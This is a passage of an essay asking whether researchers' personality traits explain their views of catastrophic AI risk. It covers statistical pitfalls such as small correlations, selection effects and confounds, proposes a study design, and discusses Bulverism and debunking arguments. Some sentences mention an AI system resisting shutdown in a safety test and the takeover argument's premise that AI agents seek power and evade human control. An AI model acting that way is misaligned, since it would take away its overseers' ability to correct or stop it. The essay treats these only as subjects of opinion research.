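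Even the three surviving results need caution. Byrd's analysis included the number of tempting wrong answers and the number of right answers as separate predictors, but on average these added up to 13.7 of the 14 questions. One score therefore nearly determines the other, and a regression can't reliably separate their effects. On the question about names, more right answers and more tempting wrong ones both predicted the same view, which is hard to make sense of. Because Byrd analysed philosophers and laypeople together, his results also don't show how well reflection predicts disagreement among philosophers alone.

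### Toxicologists judging chemicals

Toxicologists have to judge how dangerous something is from incomplete evidence, which makes their disagreements more like those about AI. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues surveyed the members of Canada's toxicology society in 1993 for *Intuitive Toxicology II* and received 150 replies, a 31% response rate. They asked whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, and whether people can be reasonably sure that a chemical will cause cancer in humans if a study finds that it does in animals.

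Neil, in *Intuitive Toxicology*, had already reported differences between toxicologists in industry, universities and government in the United States. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement:

| Statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal reactions are a reliable guide (Canada) | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (Canada) | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
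| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (US) | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |

Canadian toxicologists in industry trusted animal studies about as much as other toxicologists did, but they were less trusting than the others when a study had found cancer. This difference could reflect a bias in favour of their employers. Slovic and colleagues warn that people in industry also had more experience of working with humans and testing products, which might have given them good reasons to doubt that a result in rats would apply to people. Each group had only 37 to 60 members, so the Canadian gap alone could be due to chance, but it matches the American one. In *Evaluating chemical risks*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1997) found that in Britain, too, toxicologists in industry had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than academics did.

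The Canadian survey also measured attitudes closer to authoritarianism and SDO. Slovic and colleagues averaged each toxicologist's risk ratings of 38 hazards, from nuclear power to street drugs, and compared that average with how much the toxicologist agreed with statements about society. Toxicologists saw more risk if they thought people in authority tend to abuse their power (0.25) or that the country would have fewer problems if it treated people more equally (0.20). They saw less risk if they thought it acceptable for society to impose very small risks on people without their consent (−0.20).

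The directions are consistent with the idea, from research on cultural cognition in the public, that dislike of hierarchy makes people more alert to risk. But single statements about power and equality are poor substitutes for the full scales. Agreement that experts should make decisions about health risks, which sounds like deference to authority, had no significant link with perceived risk (−0.07).

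The averages may also reflect a general readiness to see danger. Toxicologists who rated the risk from nuclear power as high tended to rate the risk from street drugs as high too (0.32), although the two have little in common. This tendency extended to technical judgements. Slovic and colleagues described two real chemicals without naming them and summarised the animal evidence. Toxicologists who gave higher risk ratings on average were more likely to call one of them a probable human carcinogen (0.19) and to judge the other more toxic (0.24).

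For the first chemical, the researchers showed everyone the same results from four animal studies and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight toxicologists agreed with the official American expert panel on all four. The researchers also looked for predictors of these judgements. Women saw stronger evidence than men did, and people who *disagreed* that those in authority abuse their power saw stronger evidence than those who agreed. The result for attitudes to authority is the opposite of the pattern for perceived risk in general. It may be due to chance, but it shows that predicting a technical judgement from someone's attitude to authority would be unsafe.

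### What carries over to AI

If AI researchers are like psychologists, the correlation between any one trait and their view of a disputed question is unlikely to be much above 0.2. In a sample as small as AE Studio's 125 alignment researchers, a true correlation of 0.18 would reach statistical significance only about half the time, even without a correction for testing many traits. Finding no correlation in a small survey is therefore weak evidence that traits don't matter, and a large correlation found in one would probably shrink in a bigger sample.

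None of these surveys tested whether traits have larger effects where feedback is scarce, as it is in AI. A toxicologist who underestimates a chemical's danger may eventually see people fall ill, but a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% has no series of past extinctions to check that estimate against. With less evidence to constrain their judgement, AI researchers might rely more on temperament. Sulik and colleagues deliberately chose disputed themes, so their results can't show whether traits matter less where the evidence is decisive. Philosophers get even less feedback than AI researchers do, and personality predicted little of what they thought, though that test was too weak to be conclusive.

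The direction of a link between a trait and a view in another field does not predict its direction for AI risk. Tolerance of ambiguity could make someone more open to a speculative argument about AI takeover, or more comfortable leaving the question unanswered. The disputes in psychology were also mostly about what makes a good explanation, whereas the probability of an AI catastrophe is a forecast. Traits may therefore have more influence on whether AI researchers prefer an engineering or a philosophical approach than on the probabilities they give.

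The example of the toxicologists suggests a more specific hypothesis about employers. Researchers at AI companies and universities might agree that safety tests are a good guide to how AI systems behave in use, but disagree once a test shows a system resisting shutdown. O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers more often think the public worries too much, which is consistent with this hypothesis, but they did not ask about test results.

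Traits might affect which part of AI research people join more than they affect disagreements within each part. Sulik and colleagues cite research by Babbage and Ronan on scientists in fields from physics to anthropology, in which personality correlated at 0.28 to 0.38 with broad views about how the world works. These correlations are well above any found within psychology, presumably because physicists and anthropologists differ more from each other than two psychologists do.

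## Why a trait says little about one person's view

Among psychologists, the strongest correlation that Sulik and colleagues found between a trait and a disputed view was 0.18. If a future survey of AI researchers found a correlation of 0.2 between some disposition and worry about catastrophic risk, it would be weak evidence about why a particular researcher is worried, because many researchers would not fit the pattern. There are also several reasons to doubt that the survey would have measured the correlation correctly, or that the disposition caused the worry.

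### What a correlation of 0.2 means for one person

The usual way to interpret a correlation is to square it. A correlation of 0.2 squared is 0.04, so the trait accounts for 4% of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in worry.

Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call it misleading to square a correlation and report the result as the percentage of variance explained. In their example, a player tosses a nickel and a dime and wins the value of each coin that lands heads. The correlation with the total payoff is 0.45 for the nickel and 0.89 for the dime, so the dime counts twice as much, in line with its value. Squaring gives 20% and 80%, as if the dime counted four times as much. Likewise, a correlation of 0.2 is half as large as one of 0.4, but it looks a quarter as large when the two are reported as 4% and 16% of the variance.

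A count of people is easier to understand. If the trait and worry are both normally distributed, the chance that someone above the median on the trait is also above the median on worry is:

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π = 0.5 + 0.201/3.142 ≈ 0.56

A guess that a high scorer is more worried than most people would therefore be right about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin flip. A popular way of displaying effect sizes that Funder and Ozer describe gives 60, but it suits variables with two natural categories, such as treated and untreated patients. For scores split at the median, the approximation they give is 57.

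Even an extreme score on the trait doesn't help much in predicting how worried a person is. Someone two standard deviations above the average scores higher than about 98% of people, but her expected level of worry is only 0.4 standard deviations above average. She has about a 66% chance of being more worried than the median person.

Small correlations can still be important. Funder and Ozer report that the average published correlation in both social and personality psychology is 0.21, which is probably too high because journals tend to publish striking results. The correlation between taking a drug such as ibuprofen and feeling less pain is about 0.14. In baseball, a batter's skill correlates only 0.056 with the result of a single at-bat, but over a season of about 550 at-bats the difference in skill is worth millions of dollars in salary.

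A trait might influence opinions about AI in a similar way, by nudging a person each time she chooses what to read or whom to talk to. But her present opinion already reflects all those nudges. A correlation of 0.2 between the trait and that opinion would therefore include their accumulated effect, and multiplying it by years of reading would count that effect twice.

*Not all effects are indispensable* warns against treating every small effect as important. A correlation of 0.2 between a trait and worry about AI may matter for a group. If everyone who joined a laboratory scored one standard deviation above average on the trait, and the trait caused worry, the employees' mean level of worry would be about 0.2 standard deviations above average. The trait would still be a poor basis for guessing what any one employee thinks.

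### Small samples and long lists of questions

The one ordinary correlation between a trait and an opinion that AE Studio reports for alignment researchers was 0.19, between discounting future money and supporting theoretical work. It came from about 125 people. To find the range of true correlations compatible with such a result, statisticians convert it to a scale on which sampling errors are nearly normal (the inverse hyperbolic tangent), add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert back:

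0.19 → 0.192 ± 1.96/√(125 − 3) = 0.192 ± 0.177 → 0.015 to 0.35

The true correlation could be too small to matter, or almost twice as strong as the strongest link between a trait and a view in the survey of psychologists.

*At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013) used simulations to find how many people it takes before an estimated correlation comes within about 0.1 of the true value and stays there. The simulations drew people one at a time from populations with known correlations and recalculated the estimate after each new person. When the true correlation was 0.2, four in five samples had reached that point by 238 people. However, a misplaced parenthesis in the code had changed the margin. The corrected code, in nicebread's *corEvol*, gives 259 people for the margin described in the paper.

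In one online study, people answered questionnaires about their motives. After 20 people had answered, the correlation between hoping for power and fearing a loss of control was 0.69. After 274 people it was 0.26, and it had settled near that value only after 161.

Small samples also exaggerate the correlations they detect. With 125 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.18 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.10, a survey of that size has only about a 20% chance of producing a significant result, and any significant result in the right direction will overestimate the correlation by at least 75%.

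The number of questions creates another problem. Suppose that a survey measures 15 traits and 20 opinions, and that none of the traits has anything to do with any of the opinions. The researchers can test 300 pairs, and at the 5% level they should expect this many significant results by chance:

300 × 0.05 = 15

Because many traits and opinions overlap, these false results tend to occur together, so one survey might produce five and another thirty. If a write-up described only the most interesting few, they would look like real discoveries.

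In a more realistic case, some of the links are real. If 30 of the 300 pairs have a true correlation of 0.10 and the other 270 have none, the survey of 125 people would detect about 6 of the real links and produce about 13.5 false ones. Fewer than a third of its significant results would be real.

A strict correction for 300 tests divides the 5% threshold by 300, which gives about 0.00017. AE Studio's correlation had a p-value of 0.03, so it falls far short of passing. If there were no link, a correlation at least that strong would still turn up 3% of the time. In a sample of this size, only correlations above about 0.33 would pass, and few real links between traits and opinions are that strong. The correction would remove nearly all the true results along with most of the false ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by naming a few predictions before they see the data. AE Studio didn't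 claim to have done so. It describes its project as exploratory and asks others to check the results with narrower studies.

A very large sample gives a fairly precise estimate of a correlation's size, but it also makes trivial correlations statistically significant. *Crud (Re)Defined* traces the history of the "crud factor", the idea that everything correlates with everything else in research on behaviour. In large surveys, even deliberately irrelevant questions have sometimes shown correlations of about 0.1 with behaviour. If 8,000 AI researchers took a personality test, some trait would almost certainly correlate with worry about AI risk. A prediction that the trait correlates with accepting one argument but not another would be harder to confirm by accident.

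### Unreliable scales and a narrow range of scores

Poor measurement has the opposite effect on average, making real links look weaker. The reliability of a scale is, roughly, how closely it would agree with itself if the same people took it again without having changed. Two unreliable measures weaken a correlation in this way:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true correlation between a trait and worry is 0.30. A short personality test might have a reliability of 0.6, and a single question about the probability of extinction might have a reliability of 0.5. The survey would then find a correlation of about 0.16:

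0.30 × √(0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.16

This is a good reason not to dismiss weak results from surveys with two-item scales, but a weak measured correlation doesn't always mean the true one is strong. Correcting for unreliability increases the sampling error along with the correlation. With these reliabilities, a correlation of 0.19 from 125 people would become 0.35, with plausible values from about 0.03 to 0.65.

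Unreliable measurement is an even bigger problem when judging one person, because errors cancel out in a group average but not in an individual's score. Even with a reliability of 0.7, which is respectable for a short scale, a person who scores half a standard deviation above average has about a 22% chance of truly being below average. This uncertainty is in addition to any about how well the trait predicts a person's view of AI risk.

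A correlation also shrinks when the people in a sample are all alike. Only four of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey called themselves conservative, and as a group they scored low on traditionalism. If right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) has a correlation of 0.2 with some view of AI in the general public, and researchers' RWA scores are only half as spread out, the correlation among researchers would be about half as large:

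restricted *r* = (0.2 × 0.5)/√(1 − 0.2² + 0.2² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.10

A survey would need about 760 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the link, compared with about 190 members of the public. Comparing the four conservatives with everyone else would not help, because the average of four people can easily be off by half a standard deviation or more.

Nearly all alignment researchers score low on right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), so differences in RWA can't account for much of their disagreement. For the same reason, finding no link between RWA and their views would be only weak evidence that RWA has no effect on how people judge AI.

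### Selection into safety research

People don't end up in AI safety research at random, and the way they got there can create a correlation that doesn't exist in the wider population. Suppose that some people join because they are anxious and the danger preys on their minds, while others join because an argument convinced them. In this invented population of 10,000 people, anxiety and conviction are unrelated:

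| Type of person | Number in the population | Share who join the field | Number in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious and convinced | 2,500 | 12% | 300 |
| Anxious, not convinced | 2,500 | 10% | 250 |
| Calm and convinced | 2,500 | 10% | 250 |
| Calm, not convinced | 2,500 | 1% | 25 |

In the population, half of anxious people and half of calm people are convinced, so the correlation is zero. In the field, 55% of anxious people (300 of 550) and 91% of calm people (250 of 275) are convinced. The correlation there is −0.36, stronger than almost any that psychologists have reported between a trait and an expert's view.

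The negative correlation appears because calm people needed a reason other than anxiety to join the field, and in this example that reason was usually the argument. Nobody in the table resists arguments about AI because they are anxious, or reasons better because they are calm, but someone who surveyed only the field might draw either conclusion.

The direction of the correlation depends on how the reasons for joining combine. If anxiety and conviction each multiplied a person's chance of joining by ten, the two would remain unrelated within the field. If people rarely joined without both, the correlation could be positive. Nobody knows which of these describes AI safety, so neither a correlation among its researchers nor the lack of one shows how the trait affects people in general.

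Researchers also select themselves by choosing whether to answer a survey. Suppose anxious researchers were likely to answer because the subject troubled them, while calm ones answered only if they had strong views about policy. The sample would then show a link between calmness and strong views even if the field had none. Surveying more people in the same way would only measure the misleading correlation more precisely.

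### When worry changes the trait

Most psychological explanations of views about AI assume that the disposition came first. Liying Xu, Feng Yu and colleagues tested whether seeing robots as a threat can itself change a disposition, in three experiments with a total of 1,128 participants, reported in *Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy*. They suspected that capable robots make people feel less in control of their lives, and that people then look for order elsewhere, such as in a society with clear ranks.

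In the first experiment described in *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026), 270 people read one of two news articles written for the study. One explained how robots might take over human jobs, and the other suggested that robots might be just a fad. Participants then completed 12 items about their sense of personal control and 6 about their preference for hierarchy. Those who read the article about job loss felt less in control, and people who felt less in control preferred hierarchy more.

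The researchers did not vary people's sense of control in the first experiment, so it remained unclear whether that sense was responsible for the result. In the second, 400 people read one of the same articles and then wrote about either a time they had felt in control or an ordinary routine. The threatening article increased the preference for hierarchy among people who wrote about a routine, but not among those who wrote about feeling in control.

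In the third experiment, some of the 458 participants watched videos of robots moving boxes, opening doors and holding conversations, while others watched robots struggle with the same tasks. Everyone also read an essay about a society that either had laws ready for artificial intelligence or was unprepared. Seeing capable robots increased the preference for hierarchy only among people who had read about the unprepared society.

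These results are a serious problem for one-off surveys, which can't show whether the trait or the view came first. Suppose a survey finds that people who prefer hierarchy, and so score high in social dominance orientation (SDO), are more worried about AI. Fear of AI might have increased their preference for hierarchy shortly before the survey. Equally, people high in SDO might see life as a contest and expect machines to try to win it.

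A frightening news story could create a small correlation between worry and a preference for hierarchy, even if the two were otherwise unrelated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a story frightens half the respondents, raising their worry by 0.8 standard deviations and their preference for hierarchy by 0.4. The correlation would then be about 0.07. One story would not account for a correlation of 0.2, but years of alarming news might.

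The experiments don't show that fear of robots raises SDO itself. In *Seeking Structure in Social Organization*, Friesen proposes that hierarchy appeals to people partly because it offers structure. A worker might want clear ranks in his company, with himself near the bottom, without wanting his ethnic group to dominate another. The questions in the third experiment were about workplace hierarchy. Participants also answered within minutes of reading or watching the material, so the effect may have faded by the next day.

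Yu mentions two other limits. All the participants were Chinese, and he thinks people in more egalitarian societies might react differently. The participants may also have thought of AI in general when they read about robots. The articles described a threat to people's jobs, so the experiments are weak evidence of how fear of extinction would affect anyone.

The evidence that threats raise authoritarianism within minutes is weaker. *Experimentally induced changes in authoritarian submission as a response to threat* reports an American experiment in which about 300 people each read a text about COVID-19, terrorism, or a neutral topic. The estimated increase in submission was about 0.1 points for each threat, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Based on the data alone, the probability that the text increased submission was 86% for COVID-19 and 90% for terrorism. These probabilities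 rose to 99% and 98% only when the analysis included expectations from an earlier study in New Zealand. The COVID-19 text also did not make people more worried about COVID-19, perhaps because they were already so worried.

Descriptions of AI may also affect how suspicious people are. *Suspicious of AI?* reports experiments in which describing an AI system as more autonomous increased people's belief in conspiracies connected with AI, partly because they saw a greater threat to society. Those were beliefs about AI, not conspiracy mentality in general. But suspicion raised by reading about autonomous machines could still affect answers to a questionnaire that comes right afterward.

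People's scores on these scales remain fairly stable from year to year, so dispositions are not just moods. An experiment that shifts the average score slightly can still leave nearly everyone ranked in the same order.

### Shared causes and shared wording

A trait and a view can also be related because something else affects both. Political views are an obvious candidate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person's politics have a correlation of 0.5 with RWA and 0.3 with worry about AI. Politics alone would then produce a correlation of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 between RWA and worry. If a survey found a correlation of 0.20, controlling for politics would leave:

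(0.20 − 0.15)/√[(1 − 0.5²) × (1 − 0.3²)] ≈ 0.06

Adjusting for politics would remove most of the apparent effect of right-wing authoritarianism (RWA). But if RWA partly shapes people's politics, the adjustment removes part of a real effect. A survey that measured both at the same time can't show which came first.

Gender might have a similar but smaller influence. AE Studio found that female alignment researchers were slightly less likely than male ones to see alignment as controlling AI instead of coexisting with it. Women also tend to score higher on neuroticism. If men and women differed by 0.4 standard deviations on both neuroticism and this view of alignment, that would produce a correlation between the two of only about 0.04 in a sample with equal numbers of men and women, and a smaller one in a field that is mostly male.

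The effects of training and employer are harder to separate from those of disposition, because disposition may affect which job a person chooses. A survey could compare people who took similar jobs for accidental reasons, such as which laboratory had an opening that year, but it would need a large sample to find enough of them.

Perry found overlapping wording in the questionnaires for competitive-world belief and SDO, and the same problem could affect questions about AI. According to Replication Index's *No Evidence for A Higher-Oder Plasticity Factor* (2020), the problem arises because a scale score mixes the trait with whatever is peculiar to each item.

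A single item can be enough. Suppose that a five-item scale for dangerous-world belief includes one item about society falling into chaos, and that a survey's question about AI also mentions chaos. That item has a correlation of 0.5 with the AI question, while the other four have none. If the items in the scale have an average correlation of 0.3 with one another, the correlation between the total score and the AI question is:

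0.5/√(5 + 20 × 0.3) ≈ 0.15

A reader who saw only the total score would conclude that people who believe in a dangerous world worry more about AI, when the survey had found only that people who agree with one statement about chaos tend to agree with another. Replication Index recommends a statistical model that treats the trait as what the items have in common. Anyone with the data can also do a cruder check by leaving out the suspicious item and recalculating the correlation. If the correlation disappears, the item's wording probably produced it.

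### From the public to researchers, and to one named person

Most evidence about these dispositions comes from the general public, and applying it to researchers requires assuming that their minds work the same way on this subject. The link between a disposition and a view can differ even between groups of ordinary people. *Right-wing authoritarianism linked to perceived threat from minoritized groups* (Dolan, 2025) reports that in various countries, people high in right-wing authoritarianism were more likely to see minorities as a threat, but that the link was stronger in some countries than in others.

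A correlation could also change while the effect of the trait stayed the same. Suppose that each extra standard deviation of a trait raises a person's estimate of catastrophic risk by two percentage points. If the public's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is 0.2. AI researchers have read more arguments on both sides, and their estimates might have a standard deviation of 20 points. The trait would affect a researcher's estimate as much as anyone else's, but the correlation would be 0.1. If researchers' trait scores were also half as spread out as the public's, the correlation would be about 0.05, and a survey would need more than 3,000 researchers to detect it reliably.

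Temperament might also affect researchers' views differently from the public's. It may have more influence on people who have never heard the takeover argument, because they have little to go on except a general feeling about machines, companies and the future. A researcher can check some of the argument's premises against systems she works with, but people with more knowledge can also find more reasons for what they already believe. Both effects are plausible, and evidence about the public can't establish how strongly temperament influences researchers.

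Applying these results to a named person is even harder, because commentators rarely have the person's questionnaire scores and rely instead on interviews, essays and social media posts. Public figures choose what to publish, write for an audience and often speak for an organisation, so a chief executive may sound confident because the job requires it.

Suppose that an observer's guesses about people's traits have a correlation of 0.3 with their real scores, and that the scores have a correlation of 0.2 with worry about AI. If the guesses are related to worry only through the trait, their correlation with worry is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The chance of correctly guessing that someone is more worried than the median person then becomes:

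1/2 + arcsin(0.06)/π ≈ 0.52

Guessing one person's view from a trait is hardly better than a coin toss. Such guesses may seem far more accurate because the observer already knows what the person thinks about AI. If someone calls a researcher paranoid because she warns about AI, and then explains her warnings by her paranoia, the reasoning is circular. The same applies to a critic who calls a sceptic reckless because he is calm about AI. To make the guess informative, an observer would have to judge the trait from statements about other subjects, made before the person had a known position on AI, and ideally without knowing who made them.

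### A study that could test the link

The central hypothesis is that people's dispositions affect which arguments about catastrophic AI risk they accept. To test this well, researchers would give participants full questionnaires for RWA, SDO, dangerous-world belief and competitive-world belief several weeks before mentioning AI. The questionnaires should be long enough to measure the components of RWA and SDO separately and reliably.

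The researchers would then randomly assign participants to read either the takeover argument or the misuse argument, in texts of similar length and difficulty. A third group could read about an asteroid strike. If a trait predicted as much worry about the asteroid as about AI, the most likely explanation would be general pessimism.

The researchers would ask about each premise as well as the overall probability of catastrophe. For the takeover argument, participants might rate how likely it is that AI agents will have goals incompatible with human welfare, that such agents will seek power, and that people will fail to stop them. This would show which premises people with different dispositions disagree about. Someone who thinks machines will seek power but is sure people could stop them may give the same final estimate as someone who doubts that machines will have goals at all. The researchers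 would ask separately how bad the outcome would be and what governments should do.

The main test would be an interaction, which means that the effect of the trait depends on the argument. With worry measured in standard deviations, the model is:

worry = *a* + *b* × trait + *c* × argument + *d* × (trait × argument)

The argument variable is 0 for misuse and 1 for takeover. The effect of one extra standard deviation of the trait is *b* for people who read the misuse argument and *b* + *d* for those who read the takeover argument. If dangerous-world belief mainly makes people fear other people, *b* might be 0.15 and *d* might be −0.10, so the effect for takeover would be 0.05. If the belief just made people more worried in general, *d* would be zero.

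The sample has to be large enough to detect a realistic effect size, *d*. In *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) recommend first considering how an effect might vary between people and then working out the average. Suppose three quarters of participants have settled opinions, so their disposition doesn't affect which argument they accept. If *d* is 0.4 among the rest, the average is only 0.1, and a study planned for 0.4 would be far too small.

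The study would need about 3,100 people in those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between the two arguments. That is about four times as many as it would need to detect a plain correlation of the same size. Testing six predictions and correcting for that would raise the number to about 4,800. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed 4,260 surveys, so a study of this kind would need one of the largest samples in the field.

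The study would need fewer participants, about 1,200, if everyone read both arguments in a random order and ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.5. However, the first argument may influence how people judge the second. The researchers could check for this by comparing the two orders, though a small influence would be hard to detect.

Even this study would not show whether a trait causes people to respond differently, because researchers can assign arguments at random but not traits. If people high in RWA responded differently to the misuse argument, the cause might still be their politics. Measuring politics, gender, training and employer would narrow the possibilities. To check whether the arguments had changed the trait, the researchers could copy the American experiment on threat and authoritarianism, which gave each person a random half of the items before the text and the other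 half after it, so that nobody had to answer the same question twice.

The public and researchers should get the same questionnaires and arguments, and the study should include more high scorers than a random sample of researchers would. Students starting doctorates in computer science would be especially useful, because most haven't yet chosen whether to work on safety. A follow-up after three months would show whether the arguments had any lasting effect. Repeating the questionnaires every year or two would show whether anxious students are more likely to go into safety research, or whether people become more anxious after they start.

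## Whether explaining a view by its holder's disposition counts against it

Suppose researchers ran such a study and found that a disposition causes some people's views of AI risk. A sceptic might then dismiss the people who warn about AI as merely anxious, and they might dismiss the sceptic as merely complacent. Both sides would be treating an explanation of a view as an objection to it, which is often, but not always, a mistake.

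### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

A person commits the genetic fallacy by drawing a conclusion about a claim based solely on its origin (*Genetic Fallacy*, 2018). In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control because a study found that voters wouldn't elect her otherwise. Whether she took the position to win votes or courageously took it despite losing donations, her motive wouldn't make it right or wrong.

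Ward (2010) explains in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* that, on the traditional view, the genetic fallacy confuses how someone arrived at an idea (the context of discovery) with what supports it (the context of justification). A mathematician might look for a proof out of envy, for example, but the envy has no bearing on whether the proof works. Bartlett (1989), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Philosophy*, uses mathematics to argue similarly that philosophers' personalities may influence what they think without making philosophy merely subjective.

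The writer C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" in the 1940s for a common version of the mistake, assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly. He named it after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his mother dismiss his father's geometry with the words "Oh you say that because you are a man." A reader's comment on *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (A Pilgrim in Narnia, 2017) quotes Lewis as saying that the Bulverist tries to show "that the other man has causes and not reasons".

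Lewis's example is a man who believes he has a large bank balance. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, one has to do the sum, because studying his psychology can't settle it. If the sum shows that he is wrong, then it is worth asking why he made the mistake, but not otherwise.

The probability of an AI catastrophe is much harder to check than a bank balance, and experts still disagree about it after weeks of discussing it together. When no calculation satisfies everyone, it is more reasonable to ask how reliable the people making the estimates are, but questioning their reliability requires a better argument than Bulver's.

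### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because what caused it does not track the truth. Applied to a disposition D, such as dangerous-world belief, it goes:

1. D caused this person's belief about catastrophic AI risk.
2. D does not track the truth about AI risk, so it would have produced the same belief whether or not the risk was real.
3. Therefore, the belief is unjustified.

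Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the belief is false. Klement points out that a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. We can infer that a belief is false from its source only if that source is wrong more often than right, and such sources are rare. So even if every worried researcher's belief were unjustified, that would not be evidence that AI is safe.

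The first premise is ambiguous, because a cause of a belief may or may not be among the person's grounds for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, says he believes that his friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory is both a cause of the belief and a reason for it. A disposition can also cause a belief by leading someone to reasons for it. An anxious student might read a book about AI that a calmer student would not have read, and find its argument convincing. She would not have the belief without the anxiety, but her grounds for it are the book's argument. Similarly, a man who learned first aid because he worries about accidents still knows first aid.

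The argument therefore also needs the assumption that the person has no good grounds for the view apart from the disposition's influence. To defend this assumption, a critic has to examine those grounds, which means returning to the arguments about AI.

The size of the influence matters too. In *How do philosophers and nonphilosophers think about philosophy?*, Andow (2022) says the influence is troubling when a person's belief is much more likely given her personality than it would be with a different one. If a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with worry, the chance of being more worried than most is 56% for people who score high on the trait and 44% for those who score low. That difference might justify a small loss of confidence in the belief, but hardly giving it up. Andow adds, citing Yaden and Anderson, that a link between a trait and a belief can undermine the belief, vindicate it or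 be irrelevant to it.

### Whether a disposition tracks the truth

The second premise may seem obviously true, since anxious people worry about many things that never happen. But frequent false alarms don't show that a person is bad at telling real threats from false ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates that ability from the readiness to sound an alarm. It measures the ability with a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

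d′ = z(share of real threats caught) − z(share of false threats that cause an alarm)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. At a d′ of 0, a person sounds the alarm equally often for real and false threats.

Suppose that an alert assessor catches 84% of real threats but also sounds the alarm for 50% of false ones. A calm assessor catches 50% of real threats and sounds the alarm for 16% of false ones. Their scores are:

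alert: 1 − 0 = 1

calm: 0 − (−1) = 1

They are equally good at distinguishing real threats from false ones, and differ only in their threshold, which is how much evidence they need before they sound the alarm. If each of them judges 1,000 possible threats, of which 100 are real, the results are:

| | Alert assessor | Calm assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats caught | 84 | 50 |
| Real threats missed | 16 | 50 |
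| False alarms | 450 | 144 |
| Correct judgements in total | 534 | 806 |
| Chance that a threat is real after an alarm | 16% | 26% |
| Chance that a threat is real after no alarm | 3% | 6% |

The calm assessor is right far more often, but only because most of the threats are false. The alert assessor catches 34 more real threats but raises 306 more false alarms, so her threshold is better if missing a real threat is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm (306/34 = 9). If only 10 of the 1,000 threats were real, a miss would have to be more than 99 times as bad. Neither assessor is therefore the poorer judge, since the better threshold depends on how common real threats are and how bad each kind of error is.

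Missing a threat of extinction would be extraordinarily harmful, which favours a low threshold for sounding the alarm. But if the harm from a miss were treated as unlimited, the best policy would be to sound the alarm about everything, and the alarms would then carry no information. False alarms about AI also do harm, such as delaying medicines.

This defence of the alert assessor covers decisions about when to sound an alarm, not estimates of probability. In the example, she sounds the alarm once the evidence makes a real threat about 6% likely, and he waits until it is about 15% likely. If both put the chance at 10%, she would sound the alarm and he would not. But if her temperament makes her say 30% when the evidence supports 10%, she has made an error, even if her decision to raise the alarm is sensible.

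To establish the second premise, a critic must therefore show that the disposition lowers d′ or distorts people's probabilities, not just that people with the disposition worry more. Nobody can measure d′ for human extinction directly.

### Evolved fear and wishful calm

In Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017), a psychologist argues that fear of AI is a cognitive bias that humans evolved in a more violent past. Before courts and laws existed, strangers could well be dangerous, so natural selection favoured people who became wary at small signs of unfamiliar minds, such as tracks or an abandoned campsite. Signs of greater capability should have caused more fear, which may be why people are most afraid of very capable AI. The psychologist concludes that the human mind is "hypervigilant to unknown agents" and cites the fear of ghosts and hostile aliens as further evidence.

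Hypervigilance is a low threshold for treating something as a threat, so even if this theory is true, it doesn't show that people are bad at telling dangerous agents from harmless ones. Ghosts and aliens are examples only of false alarms. To judge the instinct, one would also have to count the correct alarms, such as those where the owners of the campsite really did attack.

The instinct might still be badly suited to AI. The psychologist compares fear of AI to sweating on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, and says that our minds evolved in a past without safe walkways or "benign AIs". But everyone agrees that the walkway is safe, while people disagree about whether AI will be benign. It is Bulverism to assume that AI will be benign and then explain why people fear it.

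The essay also argues that AI will be harmless, so it is not only Bulverism. Its reasons are that pandas are cleverer than wasps but less aggressive, and that people will shape AI to serve them, as they bred dogs to do. Those claims could be wrong, particularly if machines can seek power without aggression, but they are about AI rather than the people who fear it. If they are right, they count against the takeover argument even if the theory of evolved fear is wrong.

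Other explanations of alarm have similar gaps. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* attributes the "hysteria" partly to people's attraction to scary stories, which companies and commentators exploit to gain attention. That may explain why so many people hear the warnings, but a frightening warning can still be true. The blog post *Lemoine Syndrome* extends the projection claim to Nobel laureates but offers no evidence about their psychology.

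The corresponding charge against people who are calm about the risk is wishful thinking. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes a "techno-utopian dream" in which technology repairs the world, extends life and frees the mind from the body. Someone with this dream might play down the danger, but their having it doesn't show that the danger is large. A person can also long for a cure for ageing and still expect the attempt to end badly.

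A critic could also accuse people who are calm about AI risk of self-interest, especially researchers paid by AI companies. Klement's example of the politician also applies here. The salary is a reason to check what these researchers say, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

### The symmetry problem

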